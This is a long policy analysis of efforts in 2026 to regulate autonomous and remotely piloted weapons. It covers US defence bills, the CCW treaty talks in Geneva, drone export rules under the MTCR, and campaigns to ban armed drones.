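The check need not require many analysts. If software produced 1,000 targets a day and each took ten minutes to verify, the military would need about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Deciding what counts as a non-AI source would be harder. A scout who can see the building would clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether a satellite photograph would if AI had already sharpened and labelled it. The Pentagon would have to settle such cases in its regulations, and it would have a reason to accept doubtful sources.

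Senator Elissa Slotkin and other Democratic senators introduced stand-alone bills that, according to the Arms Control Association, would give people in the United States more specific protections from AI surveillance than the committee's text would.

The table compares the directive with four of the proposals.

| Text | Must a person approve every lethal strike? | Who can make exceptions? | What happens after a breach? |
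|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review | Internal discipline |
| Senate committee, section 1647 (largely the Coons–Reed bill) | No | No waiver clause, but broad wording on crises and wars | No penalty, though the military must report incidents |
| Gillibrand | Not each one, but an operator must select the target or group, except in some defensive uses | Congress, by joint resolution | No penalty |
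| Schiff | No, but a commander is accountable for each attack or class of attacks | Nobody | The military must stop using weapons that fail a review |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | No, because oversight is enough | The sponsors' statement mentions no waiver | The sponsors' statement mentions no penalty |

### Remote control stays legal

All of these texts treat remote control as lawful, and some treat it as the safer alternative. A soldier who steered an explosive drone all the way to a truck would comply with each of them. Section 1647 and Schiff's bill exempt munitions that an operator guides by hand. Under the House bill, the pilot of a remote-controlled drone would count as the human in the loop. Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon, before requesting an autonomous weapon, to explain why one with a human in the loop would not be enough.

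The Senate's NDAA would even require the Air Force to keep the MQ-9 Reaper, its best-known remotely piloted weapon. Until September 30, 2031, Section 134 would stop the Air Force from retiring Reapers below the number in its main fleet when the bill became law. The Air Force would also have to own at least 180 Reapers from October 1, 2028. Combat losses would not violate the limit on retirements, but the minimum of 180 has no such exception, so the Air Force might have to replace aircraft that an enemy shot down.

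The committee does not seem to have been making a point about remote killing, since the same section orders a study of what should replace the Reaper and describes the replacement only as a surveillance aircraft. Still, advocates of restricting remotely piloted weapons would first have to persuade Congress to stop requiring them.

The bill would also create a combatant command for drones, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. One Senate staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the command would have some authority over testing and limited authority to buy equipment. The Pentagon is already setting up its own Autonomous Warfare Command.

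A single command for armed robots could train operators to one standard and keep all records of attacks in one place. But it would also put more of the robots under one commander, and dividing them among several would make a coup harder. The danger would be smaller if the command only prepared units for other commanders and did not direct attacks itself. Congress could write that limit into the law that creates the command.

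### An unfinished defence bill

The Senate's rules were still only a proposal when the bill stalled in July. On July 14, senators voted 50–46 to begin debating it, but they needed 60 votes, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). They were still trying to take it up on July 27. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page tracks amendments on the House floor.

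No final version of the NDAA appears to have become law by early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, an undated summary of a spending bill, refers to the NDAA as S. 4784, the number of the stalled Senate bill, which suggests it was not yet law when the committee wrote the summary. The delay is not unusual, since the previous year's act did not pass until December. But any bill this Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will expire.

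Even if Congress passes an NDAA in time, the rules on autonomous weapons may not be in it. Negotiators normally merge the House and Senate versions and often drop provisions that only one chamber proposed. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House version generally friendlier to industry and the Senate's sometimes more rigid. House negotiators might therefore resist new testing duties, although some of their colleagues have proposed stricter rules. The stand-alone bills have little chance of passing separately, and Axios considered the NDAA the most likely place for any limits on military AI.

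### Making the armed forces obey

None of these proposals sets a penalty for an official who breaks its rules on autonomous weapons. Schiff's bill comes closest to enforcement. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law, and the defense secretary would then have another 180 days to review the weapons in use. The military would have to "immediately cease all use" of any weapon he could not confirm as compliant. But the bill then asks him for any justification for "continued use" of the same weapon while engineers fix it, and a secretary who wanted to keep using it would rely on that wording.

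Courts are unlikely to enforce such a law. In 2011 ten members of Congress sued President Barack Obama over the air campaign in Libya, arguing that he needed Congress's approval. A federal judge dismissed the case because the members lacked standing. A president might also argue that Congress cannot tell the commander in chief how to fight a war.

Congress has much firmer control over money. The Senate bill already uses that control for smaller matters. For example, Section 136 would withhold 40% of the travel budget of the Air Force secretary's office until the secretary delivers a report on buying airborne command posts. Congress could likewise refuse to fund any autonomous weapon that had not passed a full review. Federal officials would have a personal reason to comply, because knowingly spending money that Congress has not made available is a crime.

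A spending ban works much better on new weapons than on software, because a unit could make the drones it already owned autonomous with a cheap update. Congress would therefore also need a rule on how weapons are used, with records that its own investigators could inspect. Section 1647 requires the records but does not give Congress a right to see them. Congress gets only an annual report on how the Pentagon is carrying out the law.

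### Germany and Belgium

Germany's parliament kept remotely piloted drones unarmed for years by controlling the money. Its budget committee must approve any military contract worth more than €25 million. In 2018 the committee agreed to lease Israeli Heron TP drones, which can carry missiles, but did not pay for the missiles. Supporters of arming the drones said this would protect German patrols abroad. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, who were part of the governing coalition, refused to support arming them. One of the party's leaders, Norbert Walter-Borjans, argued that there was only a very thin line between defending soldiers' lives and killing with a joystick.

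In November 2021, the Social Democrats accepted armed drones in a new coalition agreement, which also rejected lethal autonomous weapons beyond human control. In April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the committee approved 140 missiles.

None of the American proposals would restrict teleoperated weapons as much as Germany did before 2022. Germany's method was also simple, because nobody had to define a robot or prove who had chosen a target. But it worked only as long as a majority refused to pay for the missiles, and it ended soon after a war in Europe made them seem necessary.

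In July 2018 Belgium's Chamber of Representatives adopted a resolution asking the government to support an international ban on autonomous weapons and to make sure that Belgian forces never used "killer robots". The resolution does not bind the government as a statute would. Belgium has passed statutes against other weapons, banning anti-personnel mines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, each about two years before other countries agreed on a treaty.

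## Negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons

In November 2026 Belgium joined six other countries in asking for talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, with a draft due within a year. After five days and most of a night in Geneva, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed only to spend two more years writing a document, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

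These talks exclude remote-operated weapons because the mandate and the agreed definition cover only autonomous ones. Even if the seven countries got the treaty they want, armies could keep Reapers and other drones flown by remote pilots.

### How the convention adds a ban

The CCW, which dates from 1980, sets out almost all its bans and restrictions in separate protocols, and countries choose which protocols to join. The protocol against blinding laser weapons had 111 parties in May 2026, 17 fewer than the convention, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

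To add a protocol on autonomous weapons, the parties would normally first give a group of experts a mandate to negotiate one. The group would have to agree on a draft, and a conference of the parties would have to adopt it. Governments would then ratify the protocol individually. It would take effect six months after the twentieth ratification and bind only the countries that had joined it.

The parties make the first three of these decisions by consensus, meaning that nobody objects. One country can therefore block a protocol at three points, although it could instead let the others go ahead and not join.

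A government that doesn't plan to join a protocol still has reason to block it. If enough countries follow a rule because they think the law requires it, the rule can become customary law, which generally binds even countries that never signed a treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2 attack drone, accepted the experts' report in September 2026 only after stating for the record that the wording did not reflect settled customary law. It added that the group's work should not be a step toward a binding treaty.

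### Thirteen years of meetings

In 2013 the CCW's parties asked for informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons, which were held each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them and first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 nonbinding guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons.

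In 2023 the group received a new mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, and elements are its parts, such as a definition or a rule on testing. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, called this "a carefully crafted formula". Supporters of a treaty could regard the work as a first draft, and opponents as a discussion paper.

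The group's chair, In den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries had taken that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Their support did not speed up progress at the convention's formal meetings. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

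The consensus rule is the main reason for the delay, but the group also met formally for only ten days a year. It was still settling the definition on its last day, September 4, 2026. In den Bosch suggested stopping the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the group adopted its report that night.

### What the September report contains

The report's prohibitions apply existing humanitarian law to autonomous weapons. That law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering. The ICRC complained that the experts had failed to agree on what new prohibitions and restrictions should contain and only reaffirmed general principles.

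The restrictions are more specific. As 日本時事新聞 describes them, armies should:

- use autonomous weapons only under a responsible human chain of command
- place suitable limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of an operation
- be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible
- guard against biased data and against people relying too much on the software

The report also states that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

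The crew who loaded "military trucks" into a drone as a target type would therefore have to limit where it searched and for how long. They would have to be able to stop it only if that was feasible, which it probably would not be without a radio link, so the rule is weakest for drones that nobody can call back.

Earlier drafts required "context-appropriate human judgment and control". "Context-appropriate" meant that the amount of control could vary with the setting. A weapon guarding an empty stretch of sea might run alone for days, while the same weapon in a city might need someone watching it constantly. In September 2026, delegates discussing the final text spoke of "control and human judgment". At a meeting four days after the text's adoption, Italy's representative said that people can exercise both directly or indirectly, according to the United Nations transcript. An army could argue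 that its programmers had exercised indirect control months before an attack. Turkey said the words should not be read as requiring constant, direct control at every stage.

The report leaves out the two bans that the ICRC most wants, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban had broad support. The report does require that people be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances, which comes close to a ban on unpredictable weapons. But a commander could more easily claim to have met this general requirement than defend using a weapon that a treaty explicitly banned.

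Austria said a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. France listed other unfinished matters, including new legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on weapons that change their own mission parameters.

The report's main achievement is its definition of autonomous weapons. The United States said that agreement on a definition had "long eluded" the group. Governments can now at least argue about the same machines, but they have not accepted new duties. Turkey took even the word "must" to refer only to obligations a country already had.

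### Why governments disagree

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law assumes someone knows what an attack will hit. People who use autonomous weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck", according to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, stresses that armies are already using the technology. Austria worries that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way.

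The United States wants a nonbinding document. In a paper dated November 4, 2026, it argued that governments could change such a document more easily as technology developed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. In an earlier submission, it wrote that humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework" and that countries should spell out how that law applies.

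The American argument about flexibility is reasonable, since drone software changes quickly. But the same paper proposed finishing a first version by the end of 2029, which is slow. Negotiators could also put a treaty's technical details in an annex that is easier to amend.

Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law fully covers autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepts that people should control the weapons but wants each country to decide how. A rule that left this to each country would restrict very little. Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harm of war. Two months earlier, a Russian drone that chose its own final target had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

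China supports developing rules within the CCW, as long as everyone agrees to them. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it described these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop after launch and that can learn to exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it without giving up much.

India's position is based more on its own security and industry. Its ambassador said that countries "inhabit different security realities", and that rules should not stigmatise new technology or hold back legitimate research. India wants the group to keep deliberating and to give countries time to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. It also opposes a second set of rules written elsewhere.

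Ukraine has to consider that Russia would probably not join a protocol, so ratifying one would restrict Ukraine and leave Russia free. In 2025 Ukraine moved to leave the landmine convention, which Russia never joined. The agreed definition excludes terminal guidance, which makes a protocol easier for Ukraine to accept. But Ukraine might have to limit drones that search for targets after jamming cuts off the pilot, and it may come to need those most.

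### Five days in November

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday, November 16, with several proposals for the experts' next mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for the fastest route to a treaty. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining questions while drafting instead of repeating the same discussions. Another proposal, apparently Peru's, also called for a binding protocol but allowed two years. An earlier paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore set out options, including a way to start negotiations by majority.

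The table, based on the conference papers that 日本時事新聞 compared, shows how far apart the proposals were.

| Mandate | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Two-year proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A nonbinding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
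| Adopted by the conference | An instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States asked for ten days a year, which is what the group already had. This is odd because in September the US delegation had said the work would need more annual sessions than before, along with subgroups on legal and technical questions.

The conference ran into a dispute over observers before it reached any of these proposals. Organisations such as the European Union and the ICRC attend as observers and, by long practice, may speak. The day before the opening, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object. The dispute disrupted the first day and Russia blocked the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

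The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. It also failed to formally review how the convention was working, which is the purpose of a review conference. Disputes over who may speak help a country that wants a weak result, because they leave less time for everything else. On Friday afternoon, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) described Russia as still holding up the talks.

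The last dispute was over the word "negotiate", which Russia refused to accept in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word and that everyone had settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, November 21.

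The group's new task is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", again without prejudging its nature. The instrument should set out how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how to put it into practice. The group must also consider whether that law needs further development. Its report in 2028 will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a "binding protocol".

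The choice of verb probably matters less than the week's arguments suggest. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution setting up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the experts in Geneva don't yet know whether their instrument will be a binding treaty.

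The group will meet on March 1–5 and from August 30 to September 3, 2027. Its chair will report progress to the parties that November. The group will meet for 20 days over the two years, compared with 30 under the previous mandate. The seven countries wanted 25 days in 2027 alone.

Switzerland called the outcome a "significant step forward", according to Jurist, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said the military powers had imposed many obstacles to a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility".

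The diplomat's assessment seems about right. The experts must now write a whole document instead of its elements, and report three years earlier than the United States proposed. But they also need consensus to recommend its legal form, so Russia or the United States can block a protocol in 2028 just as they could in 2026.

### Counting the supporters

Supporters of a treaty cite several country totals, which measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. Jurist describes these 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, and a government that is open to talks has not promised to accept the result. The count comes from a campaign that wants a treaty, but it is at least plausible, since news agencies put the figure at around 100.

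The larger figure, 163, comes from a vote on October 29 in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. All UN members can vote there, including those outside the CCW. The draft resolution called on the CCW's parties to move to negotiating an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine countries abstained, including China.

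A country could vote for this resolution without supporting a binding treaty, because an instrument need not be binding. The resolution doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate, but it shows that few governments are willing to oppose negotiations openly. The committee's 2025 resolution got 156 votes (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) and asked only that the experts complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". Support has grown slightly since then, even though the request is now stronger.

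### Consensus or a treaty among the willing

Article 8 of the convention provides a way around the first veto. Any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN secretary-general must call a conference on it if a majority of the parties (65 of 128) agree. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. That is enough to call a conference, though they might not all ask for one that the military powers opposed. Panama suggested exploring this option in September.

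Using Article 8 would probably not get a protocol adopted, though. The article requires the conference to adopt a protocol the same way governments adopted the original convention, which was by consensus. A majority could therefore start negotiations despite Russia's objections, but Russia could still block the protocol.

Supporters could instead take a text to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. A few days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Willing countries could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did on landmines.

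Many governments are reluctant to leave the CCW because the main military powers belong to it. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere. South Korea and Japan also stressed the importance of including the major powers. 日本時事新聞 argues that if China, Russia and North Korea stayed out of a treaty, it would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs.

That could happen with a CCW protocol too. Russia could let one pass and then never ratify it, and Japan would be in the same position. Under consensus, the military powers help to write the text and might follow it even without joining. But they can also remove whatever they dislike, as the missing paragraphs in the September report suggest.

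A treaty among willing countries could ban weapons that target people and forbid members to sell or help make them. Its effect would depend on who joined. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* article, lists France, Germany and Italy among 50 countries that called in October for a negotiating mandate. All three have large arms industries, so their membership would matter even if the United States and Russia stayed out. But France had said in September that it would work toward any mandate that could win consensus, which suggests it might hesitate to go ahead without its allies.

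Countries that want a strong treaty would probably do best to spend the next two years in Geneva preparing a complete text, then take it to the General Assembly if someone blocks it. Starting elsewhere now would be faster, but they would have to write much of the treaty without the military experts who attend the CCW. But if they wait, autonomous weapons may be so common by 2028 that fewer armies will want to give them up.

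### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

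Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. China's account added that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but this general principle includes nothing specific about weapons.

The version Bessent described might not rule out autonomous weapons, even if both governments signed it. A commander who orders the launch of a drone that hunts for trucks is involved in a military decision, even though she does not choose which truck it attacks. An agreement would have to specify which decisions people must make, and the experts in Geneva have spent years arguing about that.

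The US and Chinese governments have put a narrower commitment in writing. In their accounts of a November 2024 meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden, both wrote that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

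## Limiting remotely piloted weapons between states

The Geneva talks leave out drones that a person flies and fires, but governments have long limited who may buy the larger ones. The main limit comes from a set of rules about missiles, and the United States has loosened its reading of them three times since 2020. Some governments and campaigners have wanted more, from a code of conduct for exporters to a complete ban, but none of these ideas has become a binding rule.

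### A missile rule that caught drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement that seven countries, including the United States, set up in 1987. Its 35 members try to slow the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that the strictest rules apply to "Category I" drones, which can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. Members should almost always refuse to export these drones, armed or not, and may never export a factory for making them. Members have more freedom to export Category II drones, which include those that can fly 300 kilometres with a lighter load.

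The American MQ-9 Reaper is well above the line, since it can carry about 1,700 kilograms and fly about 1,850 kilometres. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 is below it because it carries only about 150 kilograms, although it could cover some 3,000 kilometres by flying for about a day at 130 kilometres an hour. Turkey, a member of the regime, has still sold the TB2 to more than 30 countries.

Both aircraft kill people with guided weapons fired by a remote crew. The regime separates them because its founders were concerned with nuclear weapons, and 500 kilograms was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. That threshold is poorly suited to limiting remote killing. A typical first-person-view drone, with a charge of a few kilograms and a range of perhaps 20 kilometres, falls below both categories.

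The MTCR also excludes crewed aircraft. It has no presumption against selling an F-16 fighter, even though an F-16 can carry several tonnes of bombs much farther than 300 kilometres. The MTCR is therefore a rare international rule that treats an aircraft more strictly because its pilot is not on board.

### How the United States loosened it

In 2017, American officials began asking the other members to relax the rules for drones. Supporters of the change argued that foreign manufacturers were taking sales from American ones. The regime works by consensus, and the members did not agree, so in July 2020 the Trump administration changed its own interpretation of the rules to treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometres an hour. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales* named the Reaper, which cruises at less than half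 that speed, among the aircraft that would benefit.

The Biden administration kept this policy. In January 2025, it also told officials to be more flexible about selling some Category I systems to partners with strong export controls, according to CSIS.

The largest change came on September 15, 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. An American official said the aim was to be "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving that role to Turkey and China, according to Kuramitsu's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (2025). Officials still examine each sale but no longer presume that it should be denied. The change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers, and The Jerusalem Post expected it to help the United Arab Emirates and some Eastern European countries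 too. In August 2026 the United States still wanted to strengthen its drone exports, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026).

American sellers are right to point to foreign competition. China never joined the regime, although it promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and press reports name it as an exporter of Category I drones. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates bought armed Chinese drones while the United States was refusing to sell them Reapers. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further and argues that spreading more capable American missiles and drones to chosen countries is "part of the solution". American sales at least carry conditions, since the buyer needs permission to pass the aircraft on and American officials may check how it is used.

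Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could later justify one for conventionally armed cruise and ballistic missiles. The way the United States made the change adds to this danger, because if one member can move the Reaper out of the strict category by citing its speed, other members can find reasons to move the weapons they want to sell.

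### A declaration without a code

In 2016 the United States asked other governments to promise to export and use armed drones responsibly. It published a joint declaration with 44 other countries on October 5. By the end of October, 48 countries had signed (Jensen, 2016, *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*), and the total later reached 53.

Signatories to the declaration agreed on five principles: international law applies to armed drones, existing arms control matters, exporters should consider a buyer's record, exports should be open to scrutiny, and talks should continue. The State Department called the declaration a "political commitment", so it is not legally binding. The signatories planned to start work on detailed standards the following spring, according to AINonline's *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016).

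In September 2017 Amnesty International and other organisations asked the governments to write clear commitments instead of more principles and set up a process for reviewing whether countries kept them. The governments do not appear to have published any such commitments since.

One likely reason is that a code among the countries that signed the declaration would have restrained few of the main sellers apart from the United States. VOA's *US, 40 Other Countries Set Rules for Armed Drones* listed France, Israel, Brazil, Russia and China among the countries that did not sign. JD Supra's list of the first 45 signatories included Ukraine but not Turkey. A writer for Lawfare predicted at the time that the declaration would hardly affect the spread of armed drones and might hurt American exports.

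The United States, the main sponsor of a code, also lost interest in restraint. In April 2018 the new administration replaced the 2015 export policy with one meant to increase sales, and it then had little reason to finish the code.

### Smaller fleets, shorter flights

The academics who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009 wanted limits on remote-controlled weapons from the start. Its *Mission Statement* (2009) proposed discussing both a ban on armed autonomous systems and limits on how far remote-controlled ("man in the loop") systems could fly, what weapons they could carry and where armies could station them.

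A workshop in Berlin in October 2010 made these ideas more specific. The Berlin Statement called for an arms control regime that would ban armed autonomous robots and restrict teleoperated ones in four ways:

- their range and payload
- the number each country could have, by class and capability
- their endurance, meaning how long they could operate without returning
- the development and deployment of armed systems below a minimum size

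The MTCR also uses range and payload as its measures, but it restricts only exports. The Berlin limits would have applied to a country's own forces, including those of the United States. The endurance limit is the most interesting, because a Predator or Reaper can circle over a village for most of a day waiting for someone to appear. An aircraft that had to leave after two hours would be much less useful for this but could still support soldiers in a nearby battle.

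The statement passed by majority vote, and 21 participants endorsed it by name. Others disagreed with its details, its ethics or its political strategy. The minimum size has held up worst since then, because it would have outlawed most of the drones that Ukraine now depends on.

The committee soon asked for less on remote-controlled weapons. According to *ICRAC's new mission statement* (Sauer 2014), its members now demanded a binding treaty against autonomous weapons, but only "deliberations and discussions" about limiting remote-controlled ones.

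The European Parliament made a similar distinction. In February 2014 it voted 534 to 49 for a resolution that opposed unlawful targeted killings and asked European governments to include armed drones in arms control agreements. The resolution also called for a ban on autonomous weapons. It was not binding, because member states control their own defence policy. In an article in the journal Ethik und Militär that year, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch mentioned only the part about autonomous weapons. Parliament passed a second resolution, on autonomous weapons, in 2018.

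### The campaign to ban armed drones

Some groups still want to ban armed drones altogether. The Weaponized Drone Ban Treaty Campaign's *Call for International Endorsers* (2023) asks every government to ban making, testing, storing, selling and using them, and asks the UN General Assembly to do the same worldwide. It also calls for investigations of past strikes and reparations for civilian victims. It argues, among other things, that people live in fear under constant drone flights and that attackers go to war more readily when their own forces face no physical risk.

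Ann Wright, who served for 29 years in the US Army and its reserves, supports the campaign for a more practical reason. In *A Move to Ban Weaponized Drones*, Wright (2023) argues that drone crews have killed innocent people after misreading scenes that soldiers on the ground could easily have understood. She called a draft treaty "a first step". But the statement campaigners took to a peace conference in Vienna in June 2023 has no treaty articles, no definition of a weaponized drone, and no account of how inspectors would find one.

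By August 2023 about 70 organisations had endorsed it, most of them American or German peace groups. Ban Killer Drones, one of the main organisers, wanted 300 before going to the General Assembly. The campaign also started at a difficult time, presenting its statement at a conference on peace in Ukraine while Ukraine was defending itself with the weapons the treaty would ban.

### Why the larger campaign left drones out

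The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now called Stop Killer Robots) began in London in April 2013. Human Rights Watch (2013) announced it as a coalition for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". The campaign deliberately left out piloted drones, and some of its members were uneasy about that.

About 65 campaigners met the day before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was launched. Wareham (2013), in *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, records the organisers' position: "We are not enlarging the campaign's call to seek a ban on armed drones". The organisers promised to choose their words about drones carefully and asked members to complain if they got the wording wrong. CODEPINK, Drone Wars UK and Reprieve, which all opposed drone strikes, were among the groups that attended. Drone Wars UK helped found the campaign while continuing its work against the spread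 of armed drones.

The campaign's documents from 2013 and 2014 give several reasons for the choice. The moral objection was to machines deciding to kill, and a drone pilot makes that decision herself. Human Rights Watch wrote in *Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), a set of questions and answers, that weapons short of full autonomy "raise different kinds of concerns". Goose also argued that treaties usually ban weapons that are objectionable by nature, rather than ones that people misuse.

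Timing also mattered, because the campaigners' model was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which governments agreed to before any army had used the weapon. The campaigners thought they could still stop autonomous weapons this way, but drones had already spread. Noel Sharkey, a founder of the robot arms control committee, told the meeting that 76 countries had drones of some kind.

Remote control also helped the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch noted that armies could get many of the benefits of autonomy, such as losing fewer soldiers, from weapons that people controlled remotely. This argument for a ban relied on remotely controlled weapons staying legal.

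Participants at one workshop worried that banning some weapons would seem to legitimise the rest. Peter Asaro replied that the campaign against autonomous weapons was not calling drones ethical, and that others could oppose drones on different grounds. He expected a ban on autonomy to eventually affect the debate about other weapons.

Chris Jenks, a law professor who had worked on drones for the Pentagon, said in Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?* that the campaign grew out of "post-drone angst" among groups disappointed by the earlier debate on drones. The 2013 report partly supports him, because Jody Williams, who won a Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, said she first heard of autonomous weapons while writing about drones. But people can take up a second cause without it being a substitute for the first.

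A more useful criticism, made in a 2018 article in The Conversation, was that drone crews often can't tell civilians from fighters on a screen, and that autonomous aircraft will probably follow the practices of today's drone forces. By leaving out existing weapons, negotiators avoided asking whether those practices were acceptable.

Around 2020 Mary Wareham, who then coordinated the campaign, told the writers' group Collective 20 that the work against drones and the work against killer robots "will come together" as the technology advanced. The two kinds of weapon have since converged, as terminal guidance shows, but the treaty talks still separate them because of the definition that governments adopted in September 2026.

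### Whether the pilot's location matters in law

The main legal argument against banning remotely piloted drones is that they are no more unlawful than crewed aircraft. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in 2010 that a missile fired from a drone is legally no different from one fired from a helicopter.

On November 3, 2002, a missile believed to have come from an American Predator killed six men in a car in Yemen. Alston's predecessor, Asma Jahangir, asked the US government how the killing was consistent with international law. The answer depended on the same questions as it would have if a fighter pilot had fired the missile: whether the United States was in an armed conflict with the men, whether Yemen had consented, and whether the men were lawful targets.

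Many critics of drone strikes accept this. The 2017 statement from Amnesty International and its partners asked governments to recognise that the same rules govern force "whether using drones or otherwise". The political scientist Charli Carpenter found it odd that opponents of targeted killing kept arguing about drones when their real objection was to a wider practice (Carpenter, on the blog Duck of Minerva). A ban on drones would not have covered the 2011 commando raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, which also raised questions about sovereignty and consent.

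This reply refutes the claim that piloted drones are already illegal. It is much weaker against a proposal for a new treaty, because governments sometimes limit lawful weapons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of missiles because they made Europe less stable. A treaty could eliminate drones for a similar reason if they made war more frequent.

### Counting the strikes

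Supporters of such a treaty argue that attacks increase when no pilot can be killed or captured. The best-known figures come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation that tracked American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. It counted 57 strikes during President George W. Bush's eight years in office and 563, almost ten times as many, during President Barack Obama's eight years. Drones carried out most of them.

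The increase fits the argument but doesn't prove that drones caused it. Obama also wanted to withdraw soldiers from large wars, and some of the strikes may have replaced raids or bombing by crewed aircraft. In Pakistan, the Bureau's yearly count of strikes fell from 128 in 2010 to three in 2016, although the United States had plenty of drones throughout. Political decisions affected the number of strikes as much as the supply of aircraft did.

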